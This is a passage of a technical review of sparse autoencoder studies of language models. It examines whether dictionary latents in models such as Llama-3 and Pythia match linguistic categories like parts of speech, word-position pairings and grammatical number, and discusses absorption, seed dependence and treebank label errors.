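Hindupur and colleagues warn that with too much sparsity, SpaDE's latents may cover special cases instead of whole categories. In the artificial language, SpaDE separated words of the same class by their place in the sentence more sharply than the other types of sparse autoencoder did, even though the language's grammar has general word classes. Similar latents in a model of English would therefore not by themselves establish Croft's view that categories belong to particular positions.

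### Words paired with syntactic positions

Researchers can run a similar test on large pretrained models if they control the sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated 29,645 sentences from the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", using 77 occupations and five verbs. Each sentence contains three of 159 possible pairings of word and position. "The actor will see the chef", for example, has "actor" as subject, "see" as verb and "chef" as object. The template determines the pairings, so no annotator is needed, but the sentences are far more uniform than ordinary text.

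They ran the sentences through three language models and three embedding models, which turn a sentence into one list of numbers. For the language models, they used the activation at the final full stop. They trained TopK autoencoders on these activations, as well as supervised autoencoders whose training also rewarded each latent for matching one of the 159 pairings.

They measured quality as the probability that a latent fires more strongly on a random sentence with the pairing than on a random sentence without it. Chance is 50%. They assigned each TopK latent the pairing it matched best in the training sentences and scored it on new ones. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs.

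| Model | TopK: R² | TopK: quality | Supervised: R² | Supervised: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.9803 | 72.52% | 0.9676 | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.9889 | 92.63% | 0.9866 | 97.26% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.9785 | 80.84% | 0.9648 | 99.40% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.9710 | 94.11% | 0.9979 | 99.78% |
| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 0.9843 | 93.97% | 0.9894 | 99.85% |
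| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 0.9897 | 97.94% | 0.9909 | 99.45% |

The supervised scores show that the activations contain the pairings in a form that single latents can pick out. The dictionaries, not the models, are therefore at fault for the lower TopK scores. For all three embedding models, the TopK autoencoder reconstructed the activations slightly better than the supervised one but matched the pairings less well.

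There are two reasons to be cautious about the language models' high TopK scores. First, Zhang and McCoy chose these autoencoders for their quality on labelled validation sentences, whereas they chose the ones for embedding models by sparsity and reconstruction. Second, a latent for a rare pairing can score high on quality even when its precision is very poor. For example, "actor" is the subject of about 39 of the 2,966 test sentences. If a latent for this pairing had a quality of 94%, about 175 sentences without the pairing would, on average, outrank a sentence with it.

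The score is also an average over latents rather than pairings. The TopK dictionary for ModernBERT has 1,024 latents for 159 pairings, so its low score may reflect extra latents as well as missed pairings.

Zhang and McCoy's main interest is in how a model combines a word with its position. They propose that it has one vector f for each word (the filler) and one vector r for each position (the role), and that a sentence is the sum of their products:

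f(actor) ⊗ r(subject) + f(see) ⊗ r(verb) + f(chef) ⊗ r(object)

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Another set of learned weights maps the result to the model's activation. Zhang and McCoy used this formula to build a dictionary with one latent per pairing, and its quality was between 94.92% and 99.98%.

If the formula is right, "chef" as subject and "chef" as object share a component that two separate latents would hide. To test the formula on new combinations, Zhang and McCoy fitted it without any examples of seven of the nouns as subjects or seven others as objects. It still accounted for 95% of the variation in the embeddings of sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 97% for combinations included in the fitting. This is some evidence that models reuse a word's representation across positions, which a grammar of wholly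 separate slots would not predict. The test covers only two positions in one template, and the 159 pairings do not include a general class of nouns.

### Splitting and absorption

The training loss itself causes some mismatches. Suppose the activation at "this" is a direction f₁, shared by all determiners, and the activation at "the" is f₁ + f₂, where f₂ is specific to that word. If the dictionary had one latent for each direction, both would fire with strength 1 at "the", and the L1 penalty would be 2.

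Now let the direction of the second latent be f₂ + δf₁, with δ between 0 and 1. The general latent then needs a strength of only 1 − δ at "the":

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the penalty is 2 − δ, so training favours δ = 1. The determiner latent is then off at "the", and the narrower latent represents both features, which is called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) proves a similar result for cases where one feature occurs only together with a broader one. In these cases, more absorption always lowers the sparsity loss, provided that the narrower feature occurs at all.

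If 600 of a corpus's 1,000 determiners are "the", a determiner latent with full absorption fires only on the other 400. It has precision 1 and recall 0.4, although the model represents all 1,000 as determiners. A usage-based linguist would similarly predict a broad latent alongside narrower ones for frequent words, but would expect the broad latent to fire on "the" as well. Under absorption, the broad latent doesn't fire on frequent words that have their own latents. A researcher can also check whether the direction of the latent for "the" contains the component shared by other determiners.

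The loss can also produce splits, even in an artificial language with a single noun class, if some nouns are frequent enough to get their own latents. There may then be no general noun latent.

Mergers can also arise without any fault in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training for reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. If every noun phrase in an artificial language began with a determiner, and determiners occurred nowhere else, one latent could serve for both "determiner" and "start of a noun phrase". The language's designer can prevent this by adding noun phrases without determiners, whereas a researcher working on natural text has to search for sentences where only one of the two properties is present.

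### Different seeds and different sizes

A latent that matches a word class may also be an accident of one training run. An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which depend on a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. With 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their latents. They saw the same effect in three language models, on two datasets and with several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity.

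The 30% is an average over the whole dictionary, so latents for common grammatical classes may recur more or less often than latents for rare topics. Anyone who reports a latent for determiners should therefore repeat the training with other seeds. Recurrence would still not prove that the latent is a feature of the model, since the same loss can produce the same absorption in every run.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a complete list of indivisible features. They showed that dictionaries are incomplete by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and found that latents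 in a large dictionary often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one. For example, a latent for "the" might decompose into "determiner" and "definite".

Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. That is reasonable for building a useful tool, but it creates a problem for linguistics. If a small dictionary has one latent for nouns and a large one has 50, we can't take either number as the number of noun categories in the model.

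### Latents from untrained models

The comparison of trained and randomised models mentioned earlier comes from Heap and colleagues' *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A transformer with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a latent that fires only on "the" can form in such a model without the model having learned anything about English. For a class with few members, such as determiners, a few of these latents together can match the label well.

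A word-class study should therefore train the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model and score it the same way. Only the trained model's advantage over the untrained copy can count as evidence of learned grammar. Using classes with thousands of members, or words whose class depends on the sentence, would make the test harder to pass by memorising words. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds another control by randomising parts of the autoencoder instead of the model.

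### Newer dictionaries

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several newer designs that address these defects: dictionaries that nest several scales within one another, dictionaries with gates between parent and child latents, and methods that look for subspaces instead of single directions. A gate that let the latent for "the" fire only when the determiner latent fired would rule out absorption between them. It would also build in the assumption that categories form a hierarchy, which a linguist might want to test.

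One result in their survey shows how much such assumptions can matter. Group Bias Adaptation is a training method that sets targets for how often latents should fire. On synthetic data with known features, it recovered 100% of the features when its targets covered their true frequencies and 3.9% when they did not, but nobody knows the true frequencies in a language model.

### Languages without sharp classes

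The artificial grammar used by Hindupur and colleagues assigns every word to one class, so their experiment measures how often a dictionary misses sharp categories. It does not test whether the categories of English are sharp. Its error rates also do not apply to English, which has a far larger vocabulary and many words that belong to more than one class.

SpaDE does well on compact clusters because its design assumes them, so its results could mislead where categories are graded. Given a continuum from typical nouns to typical adjectives, it might place prototypes at intervals and produce a series of latents that looked like separate classes. An artificial language could test this if some of its words followed the noun rules 90% of the time, others 60% and others 30%. If an autoencoder produced much the same latents for that language as for one with sharp classes, we could not tell from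 its latents for English whether a category was graded or sharp.

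## Parts of speech in a dictionary for Llama 3

English has no grammar written in advance, so researchers studying a model of English have to compare its latents with a treebank. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) did this for all 17 UD word classes in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. No class had a single latent of its own, but a fairly small group of latents could identify most members of each class. It is less clear than they suggest that these groups reflect grammar and not just knowledge of individual words.

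### From labelled words to groups of latents

Bondielli and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with a published TopK autoencoder. Each of the model's activations has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder's dictionary has 32 times as many latents, or 131,072. They took activations from layer 30, close to the output, while the model read GUM, the English treebank that labels "my" as a pronoun. The release they used has 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens from academic writing, blogs, news, legal texts and other genres. All but 826 of the latents fired at least once.

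Llama splits some words into pieces, but GUM gives each word one label. Bondielli and colleagues used the latents at the first piece, arguing that the word's identity first becomes available there. This is doubtful for long words, because Llama processes text from left to right. If it splits "carelessness" after "careless", the first piece looks like an adjective. *Feature Hedging* (2025), another study that looks for word classes in latents, uses the last piece.

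For each class, Bondielli and colleagues trained a probe to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a word is a determiner. The probe receives the values x of all the latents and computes a probability:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·x + b))

The list β contains one coefficient per latent. A positive coefficient makes "yes" more likely when the latent fires, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero means that the probe ignores the latent. In its standard form, training minimises

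‖β‖₁ + C Σᵢ sᵢ log(1 + e^−yᵢ(β·xᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is 1 for members of the class and −1 for all other words. The sum shrinks as the probe fits the labels better, and the weights sᵢ give members and non-members equal influence, however few members there are. The other term is an L1 penalty like the one in autoencoder training, and it drives most coefficients to zero. Bondielli and colleagues set C to 0.1.

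The probes still used many latents, including 10,043 for nouns and 2,647 for determiners. To see how many were needed to cover a class, Bondielli and colleagues ranked the latents with positive coefficients from largest to smallest and calculated the coverage of the top k:

Cov_c(k) = (1/|T_c|) Σ_{t ∈ T_c} 1[some latent ℓ in L_c^(k) has a_ℓ(t) > 0]

Here T_c is the set of words in class c, L_c^(k) is the set of the k highest-ranked latents, and a_ℓ(t) is the value of latent ℓ at word t. The bracket is 1 if at least one of those latents fires and 0 otherwise. Suppose the top determiner latent fires on 60% of determiners and the next one on another 36%. Coverage is 0.6 with one latent and 0.96 with two. The group for a class contains the fewest top-ranked latents needed to reach 0.95 coverage, so the determiner group would have two.

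Coverage measures recall but not precision. A latent that fired on every word in the treebank would have a coverage of 1 for every class, and only the ranking keeps such latents out. The ranking is imperfect because a latent's coefficient depends on how strongly it usually fires. A latent with values ten times as high needs a coefficient only a tenth as large to have the same effect. A different ranking might therefore yield smaller groups.

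### What 498 latents can do

The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, about 0.4% of the dictionary. Of these latents, 12% belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues then trained a probe to choose among all 17 classes using only these 498 latents. In the table below, accuracy is the share of words that a probe labels correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 17 classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

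| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The 498 selected latents (cross-validation) | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Random latents in place of the 498 (cross-validation) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Raw activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Context-free embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

(The paper's text gives the latents a macro-F1 of 0.97, but its table has 0.78.)

The selected latents carry information about word classes, since random latents do far worse. The raw activations do better than the selected latents, so part of the mismatch comes from the dictionary or the probe and not from UD.

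A group can identify a class without being specific to it. On GUM text that they had held back, Bondielli and colleagues calculated M_{c,c′}, the share of words in class c on which at least one latent from the group for class c′ fires. From this they derived a distinctiveness score:

D(c) = M_{c,c} / Σ_{c′} M_{c,c′}

The mean score is 0.27. If every group fired equally often on a class's words, the score would be 1/17, or 0.06, which the paper treats as chance. This is a low standard, because any group chosen for firing on its own class should beat it.

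The paper describes a distinctiveness score of 1 as meaning that a class's latents fire on no other class, but the formula measures how often the *other* groups of latents fire on this class's words. Recall divided by distinctiveness therefore gives the average number of groups active on a word of the class. For determiners this is 0.977/0.350, or 2.8, so on average a determiner activates its own group and about two others.

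The table gives this number for 12 of the classes. The group sizes come from multiplying two sets of figures in the paper's appendix.

| Word class | Latents in the group | Recall on held-out text | Distinctiveness | Groups active on an average word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and") | 4 | 0.976 | 0.261 | 3.7 |
| Determiners | 11 | 0.977 | 0.350 | 2.8 |
| Prepositions | 16 | 0.981 | 0.350 | 2.8 |
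| Subordinators ("because") | 17 | 0.976 | 0.224 | 4.4 |
| Pronouns | 20 | 0.970 | 0.225 | 4.3 |
| Auxiliaries | 28 | 0.952 | 0.301 | 3.2 |
| Nouns | 34 | 0.949 | 0.336 | 2.8 |
| Interjections | 38 | 0.924 | 0.093 | 9.9 |
| Verbs | 52 | 0.952 | 0.303 | 3.1 |
| Proper nouns | 60 | 0.973 | 0.273 | 3.6 |
| Adverbs | 72 | 0.960 | 0.217 | 4.4 |
| Adjectives | 81 | 0.944 | 0.305 | 3.1 |

The groups overlapped even more in simple sentences that Bondielli and colleagues wrote using 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog" and "I walk". They counted each active group as a prediction of its class. Recall averaged 0.94 but precision only 0.19, or about five predictions per word. This was partly because some latents fire on the first word of any input. When they put "1." in front of a sentence, the latents that had fired on "I", and so had looked like pronoun latents, fired on "1" instead.

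### Group size and vocabulary size

Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, have few members and rarely gain new ones, whereas open classes, such as nouns and verbs, often do. At layer 30, the closed classes generally have smaller groups. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the differences in group size mainly to how much the vocabulary of each class varies. They advise against treating these differences as direct evidence of graded abstraction, such as the model having a more unified category of determiners than of adjectives. An older release of GUM, described in Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*, has only 23 different determiners, so a handful of latents for particular words could cover nearly all of them.

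Their explanation is plausible for determiners but does not work well for nouns. GUM contains thousands of different nouns, yet 34 latents cover about 95% of all noun tokens, while adjectives need 81. If each latent fired on only one noun, 34 could not cover that many tokens, so some must fire on a wide range of nouns. The explanation fits layer 2 even less well, since nouns need only 12 latents there, while prepositions, a closed class, need 71. Perhaps frequent prepositions have their own latents at that layer, since training tends to produce such latents for frequent words.

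However, the 12 latents may also fire on many words that aren't nouns, since mean distinctiveness at layer 2 is only 0.15. Group size alone therefore cannot show whether the model has a general category. Testing the groups on nouns that don't appear in the text used to select them would be more informative.

Determiners may come closest to having a latent of their own. One latent has a coefficient of about 5.5 in the determiner probe, whereas the largest coefficient for adjectives is 0.8. This latent could be a general determiner latent, with ten narrower ones covering the words it misses, a pattern that absorption would also produce. Bondielli and colleagues do not report its precision and recall, so we don't know how well it matches the label.

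### How much the word alone explains

A context-free embedding is the list of numbers that Llama assigns to a token before any layer has processed it. The embedding of "drink" is the same in "to drink" and "the drink", so a probe that sees only embeddings must give both the same label. It still scored the same as the latents, with an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro-F1 of 0.78. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Bondielli and colleagues that word identity plays a minor role.

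Bondielli and colleagues base the claim on a control in which they gave each word a random class and retrained the probe. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it was an adverb wherever it occurred. The probe could succeed only by memorising words, and its accuracy fell to 0.54 and its macro-F1 to 0.42. They conclude from this drop that the original result does not simply reflect memorised words.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method to measure how easily a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, scored 97.2% on real word classes and 71.2% on random ones. A probe on an untrained network that took ELMo's context-free word vectors as input scored 96.3% on real classes and 20.6 points less on random ones. Since the untrained network had learned nothing about context,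 a large gap can arise without any learned use of it.

Similar words tend to have similar embeddings. If most nouns lie in one region, a probe can separate them from verbs with a single boundary, without learning each word separately. Random labels don't follow these regions, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. Bondielli and colleagues' control is therefore good evidence that their probe did more than memorise a word list. It does not rule out that the latents mainly encode which word is present, including its usual part of speech.

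*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a related objection, that a random-label task leaves out exactly the cases in which a model has to use context. In such a task "love" always has one label, whereas in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on random labels depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. The score of 0.54 may be low partly because words are harder to identify at layer 30 than in the embeddings. That would lend some support to Bondielli and colleagues, but testing it would require running the same control on the embeddings, which they do not report doing.

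Equal averages can also hide different errors. According to Universal Dependencies, "that" occurs in GUM 1,779 times as a pronoun, 1,152 times as a subordinator, 460 times as a determiner and 21 times as an adverb. A probe that always gives it the same label can be right at most 52% of the time. The latents might do much better than the embeddings on "that" but worse on rare words, leaving the averages equal. A researcher could check this by scoring only the words that GUM places in more than one class. If the latents did no better than the embeddings on those words, the case for grammatical categories in this dictionary would be weak.

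### The current word or the next one

Near its output, a language model has to turn its activations into a prediction of the next word. A latent at layer 30 that fires on determiners might therefore represent either that the current word is a determiner or a prediction that a noun will soon follow. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary text.

Bondielli and colleagues saw one pattern that would fit the second possibility. Some adverb latents were active in simple sentences that had a verb but no adverb. An adverb is a likely next word after "I walk", so these latents may have reflected a prediction. Or they may have been general latents that the probe happened to associate with adverbs.

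Results were similar at earlier layers. The groups contained 530 latents at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, and accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.88 throughout. The yes-or-no probes did slightly worse in the last few layers, which Bondielli and colleagues suggest may be because those layers are close to the output. If information about the next word had replaced information about the current one, the scores should have fallen much further.

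But a probe for the current word's class can succeed by using latents for the next word, because the two are closely related. To separate latents for the current word from latents for the next, a researcher could compare "the happy" with "the boy is happy". A latent for adjectives should fire on "happy" in both phrases, while a latent for an expected noun should fire on it only in the first. Layer 15 would be a better starting point than layer 30, since it is further from the output and its mean distinctiveness is higher (0.32).

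### "After" and "since"

Bondielli and colleagues discuss an overlap between subordinators and prepositions, which they attribute partly to words that belong to both classes, such as "after", "by" and "since". According to *SCONJ*, an older page of Universal Dependencies' English guidelines, such words are subordinators when they introduce a clause rather than a noun phrase. "After" is therefore a preposition in "after lunch" and a subordinator in "after we ate".

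The rule splits some very common words between two classes. In GUM, "after" is a preposition 139 times and a subordinator 93 times. Even "of" counts as a subordinator 149 times, in phrases like "thinking of converting it". The older Penn Treebank gives both uses the same tag, IN. *Feature Hedging* tests its latents against that tag, so its test would not penalise a latent for firing on both uses of "after".

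Many linguists also reject UD's division. Huddleston and Pullum (2017), in *Prepositions and preposition phrases*, a chapter of their *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, treat prepositions, like verbs, as the heads of phrases that can contain many kinds of dependents. "Believe" is a verb whether it takes a noun phrase, as in "believe the story", or a clause, as in "believe she left". By the same reasoning, "after" can take either and still be a preposition. Huddleston and Pullum's class of prepositions is therefore much larger than the traditional one, although they keep a small separate class of subordinators for words such as "that" and "whether".

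Language Log's *x-elements* observes that most dictionaries and grammars classify words like "since" differently according to use, whereas Pullum argues that they are always prepositions. *Prépositions, adverbes et conjonctions en anglais* also proposes a single analysis of "after", "before" and "since", arguing that grammarians usually put each word in more than one class only because of what follows it. More broadly, it regards word classes as mainly a convenience for description and not an objective reality.

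In a thesis on the same question, Atiega applied various syntactic tests to most of the words that major grammars treat as prepositions, complementisers (words such as "that", which introduce clauses) or both. The words fell into at least 59 classes, rather than the usual two or a single combined class, much as one would expect from Croft's argument.

On Huddleston and Pullum's analysis, a latent that fires on every "after" matches the label, and the apparent merger is a product of UD's rule. But the latents support that analysis only weakly, because Llama processes "after" before the words that show which kind it is. In "Parents prosecuted after homeopathic treatment leads to daughter's death", a GUM example on the statistics page, "leads" is the first word to show that "after" introduces a clause. A model that separated the two kinds perfectly in its activations at later words might still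 have identical activations at "after". The overlap could therefore come from the measuring procedure even if UD were right.

Words that allow only one kind of continuation would make a better test. "During" takes a noun phrase and "while" takes a clause, so the model can classify each word without seeing what follows. UD puts the two words in different classes, but Huddleston and Pullum put them in the same class and "whether" in another. If a group of latents fired on "during", "while" and "after" but not on "whether", that would support Huddleston and Pullum's analysis over UD's. Researchers could also rescore the existing latents on *CGELBank* (2022), a treebank that follows Huddleston and Pullum's grammar. The *CGELBank Annotation Manual v1.2* (2023) aims to list all prepositions and subordinators, so the test set would be easy to define.

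### "Drink" and "like"

Bondielli and colleagues also found an overlap between nouns and verbs, especially for words such as "drink". The context available to the model usually distinguishes the two, since "to" or "the" comes before the word. The linguist Charles Hockett proposed a class for words that can be nouns or verbs, but as Levshina (2023) explains, a member of that class, such as "play", is still one or the other in a given sentence. The class therefore gives no reason to treat "to drink" and "the drink" alike.

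The dictionary and the way Bondielli and colleagues scored it better explain this overlap. Suppose one latent fires on every "drink" and the verb probe gives it a positive coefficient, which places it in the verb group. The whole group then counts as active whenever "the drink" appears in the text. The latent may represent the word or its meaning accurately. The error would be in scoring it as evidence of a verb category, not in the distinction between nouns and verbs.

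According to Universal Dependencies, the most frequent interjections in GUM are "like", "yeah", "uh", "oh", "um", "well", "so", "no", "okay" and "yes". Some are answers, some fill a pause, and some help a speaker organise what comes next. "Like" is tagged as an interjection 295 times, a preposition 311 times, a verb 129 times and a subordinator 79 times. There is little reason to expect one kind of activation for all of these words.

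Interjections have the lowest distinctiveness of any class, 0.093, and an average interjection activates about ten of the 17 groups. Bondielli and colleagues think this may be because annotators use the label for such varied words. They also mention that interjections are rare, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because symbols are much rarer, with 281 examples against 1,860 in the scores they report for each class, and have a distinctiveness of 0.299. Interjections may also score low because they often open a sentence, where the latents for first words fire.

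If the interjection label is at fault, dividing it should produce sets that each have a more distinctive group of latents than the whole class does. A researcher could test this by relabeling the interjections as answers, pause fillers and discourse markers. As a control, the researcher should also divide the interjections at random into sets of the same sizes, since smaller sets may score better whatever they contain.

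### Errors in the treebank

A mismatch may also arise because an annotator made a mistake or the instructions were unclear. Manning (2011), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, estimated how often this happens. At the time, programs assigned the correct Penn Treebank tag to about 97.3% of words, and he examined a sample of 100 of their errors.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share of errors |
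|---|---|
| The treebank's label was wrong | 15.5% |
| The treebank was inconsistent or had no rule | 28% |
| The right label was unclear in context | 12% |
| The decision needed wider knowledge of syntax, meaning or context | 19.5% |
| The program could plausibly have been right | 16% |
| The word was new, or new in this use | 9% |

So the label or the lack of a consistent rule was at fault in 43.5% of the cases. For example, annotators tagged "the '30s" as a number about as often as a plural noun. Manning also cites Ratnaparkhi's finding that for common words such as "about", the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of the tag.

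Manning wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct such errors, using the treebank's sentence trees to work out the correct tags. One rule changed the tag of "that" or a similar word 285 times. When he applied the rules to both training and test data, accuracy rose from 97.32% to 97.67%. Correcting the training data alone produced no gain, because the test data still contained the old errors. Scoring against uncorrected labels can therefore make a better description of English look worse.

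However, bad labels can explain only a small part of the disagreement in Llama's dictionary. The probe on Llama's latents gets 12% of words wrong. If 43.5% of a tagger's 2.7% error rate comes from the labels, they account for errors on about 1.2% of all words. Early documentation for the Penn Treebank put the treebank's total error rate at about 3%. Manning's figures cannot establish whether GUM's labels are as unreliable as Penn's, but even if they were, most of the probe's errors would need another explanation. The remaining tagging errors should not all be counted as hard cases, either. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* reports that standard taggers often fail on rather straightforward examples.

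Label errors matter more for particular confusions than for the overall score. Bondielli and colleagues found that their probe often confused adjectives with proper nouns. The Penn annotators also had trouble telling these apart and tagged words like "Australian" inconsistently. They nearly always tagged "United" in "United Airlines" as a proper noun, although it looks like an adjective. A researcher would need to check how consistent GUM's tags are for such names before concluding that a latent is at fault for firing on both classes.

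Manning does not expect better rules to settle every case. "Worth" appears 114 times in the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, tagged 65 times as an adjective, 39 times as a noun and 10 times as a preposition. Some uses are clearly nouns, as in "$150 worth of quarters". The first Penn tagging guide treats "worth" as a preposition before a measure phrase, as in "worth ten dollars", but a later manual generally treats "worth" and its complement as an adjective phrase. Manning concludes that "worth" shares some properties with both adjectives and prepositions without being typical of either, so any single tag is a convention. If the latents for both classes fired on it, they might describe it better than either tag, as with Swedish *började*.

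## Grammatical number in English and across languages

UD labels "dog" Number=Sing and "dogs" Number=Plur, giving the two values equal status. If latents matched these labels, we would expect at least one for each value. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, searched three language models for latents that affect whether the next verb is singular or plural. They found many that fire on plural nouns and hardly any that fire on singular ones. They infer that the models represent plural as a property and singular as its absence. If they are right, the mismatch comes from UD's labels and not from the dictionary. But an autoencoder could produce the same pattern even if the model represents both values.

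### Binary and privative grammatical features

A grammatical feature is binary if the grammar represents both of its values, and privative if the grammar represents only one, so that a word either has the property or lacks it. On a binary analysis of number, "dog" is singular, while on a privative analysis, "dogs" is plural and "dog" has no number. Linguists call the plural marked and the singular unmarked. Nikolai Trubetzkoy drew a similar distinction for speech sounds in the 1930s.

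A binary grammar can have a rule that applies to singular nouns, whereas in a privative grammar singular forms appear wherever nothing requires the plural. English nouns fit the privative analysis well, since the plural usually adds an ending and the singular adds nothing. Verbs seem to fit less well, because their ending appears with singular subjects, as in "the dog barks". The form without an ending is not strictly plural, since it also goes with "I" and singular "you", as *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) points out. A privative grammar can still describe these verbs if the longer form, "barks", is the default and English replaces it with "bark" when the subject is plural or refers to the speaker or the listener.

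Solinsky and Pakhomov connect their result to research on human language. According to one of Joseph Greenberg's universals (1963), when a language suspends number agreement in certain word orders, the verb always comes before the noun and is singular. Casual English has something similar in "there's two dogs outside". In experiments by Bock and Miller and others, plural nouns near the verb caused more agreement errors than singular ones, such as "the key to the cabinets are". Brain studies have also found stronger responses to plural nouns than to singular ones. These findings show that people treat the two numbers differently, but they don't show that people have no representation of the singular, since the more common value could be the default even if speakers represent both.

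If a language model's number feature is privative, no latent will match UD's Number=Sing label. Deleting the label would remove the mismatch, but evidence for the privative analysis has to come from what the model does at singular nouns.

### Swapping latents between sentences

Solinsky and Pakhomov did most of their work on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". They took three sets of pairs from earlier work and added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses.

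To measure the model's preference for singular verbs, they compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. For each verb v, the comparison is

ln P(v_singular) − ln P(v_plural)

Using many verbs guards against a false result from a single pair. For example, a latent that affects "has" and "have" might have more to do with the perfect tense than with number. The total score, B, gives more weight to verbs that are likely in the context. It gives less weight to an intervention's effect when the intervention also changes how likely the model is to produce a given verb in either form, or any verb at all.

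They looked for latents whose values differed clearly between singular and plural sentences. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. They kept latents that scored above 0.7 or below −0.7, so the same threshold applied to singular and plural latents.

They then swapped the values of a latent between the two sentences of a pair. If a plural sentence received the value from its singular partner, the strength of the effect was

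strength = (B_edited − B_plural) / (B_singular − B_plural)

Suppose B is 2 for the singular sentence and −2 for the plural one, and the edit raises the plural sentence's score to 0. The strength is (0 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 0.5, so one latent accounts for half the difference between the sentences. Reversing the roles of the two sentences gives the strength of making a singular sentence plural.

For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they trained autoencoders only on the context-free embeddings and tested every latent, 16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama.

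The table gives results for the main embedding latents in three kinds of sentence. The left number in each cell is the strength of making plural sentences singular, and the right number is the strength of making singular sentences plural.

| Model and latent | Verb after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like **does**") | Verb after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars **have**") | Verb inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers **like**") |
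|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 97 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Pythia, 365 | 0.55 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.07 |
| Pythia, 1173 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| Pythia, 108 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.56 / 0.04 |
| Gemma, 533 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama, 440 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |
| Llama, 5548 (singular) | not listed | not listed | 0.32 / 0.32 |

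Latent 5548 in Llama is the only singular embedding latent that reached a strength of 0.2 in these sentences. Some singular noun latents did appear in Pythia with the longer relative clauses.

Pythia's plural latents also differ in the meanings of the words they respond to. Latent 108 fires most strongly on words for people, such as "men", "children" and "farmers", latent 1173 on words for objects, such as "lamps", "trucks" and "boxes", and latent 365 on words related to art, learning and religion, such as "songs", "poets" and "churches". UD has a single plural label, so by its standard these latents split one category. A usage-based linguist might instead see groups of similar plurals from which a general pattern develops. But Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some latents for no good reason, since two plural latents in Pythia's first layer had almost identical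 effects. Gemma and Llama each have one dominant plural latent despite their larger dictionaries, so the groups may be peculiar to Pythia.

### Plural latents with no effect on the verb

Only some of the latents that fire on plural nouns in Pythia affect the verb when Solinsky and Pakhomov alter them. A test based only on treebank labels would count all of them as plural latents. Those that do not affect the verb may still be useful, because Solinsky and Pakhomov tested only verbs, and number also matters for other choices, such as between "it" and "they". Some may instead duplicate what other latents do.

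Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a latent with the opposite problem. Latent 961 in Pythia's fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs when they raised its value at the end of openings such as "The man that the dog sees". In unaltered sentences, however, its value depended on the number of "dog", not "man". Pythia therefore does not use this latent to make the main verb agree with its subject, even though raising its value changes that verb. They then also required a latent's value to differ between unaltered singular and plural sentences.

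Solinsky and Pakhomov could not find how Pythia identifies the subject. In a transformer, attention copies information from one word to another, and two lists of numbers, the query and the key, determine how much it copies. They expected to find a latent for "subject" in these lists. When they removed latents one at a time from a query that carries number to the verb, 11.04% of the latents weakened the connection by more than half, compared with 11.62% of random directions. The dictionary was no better than chance here, but without the random directions for comparison, those latents might have looked important.

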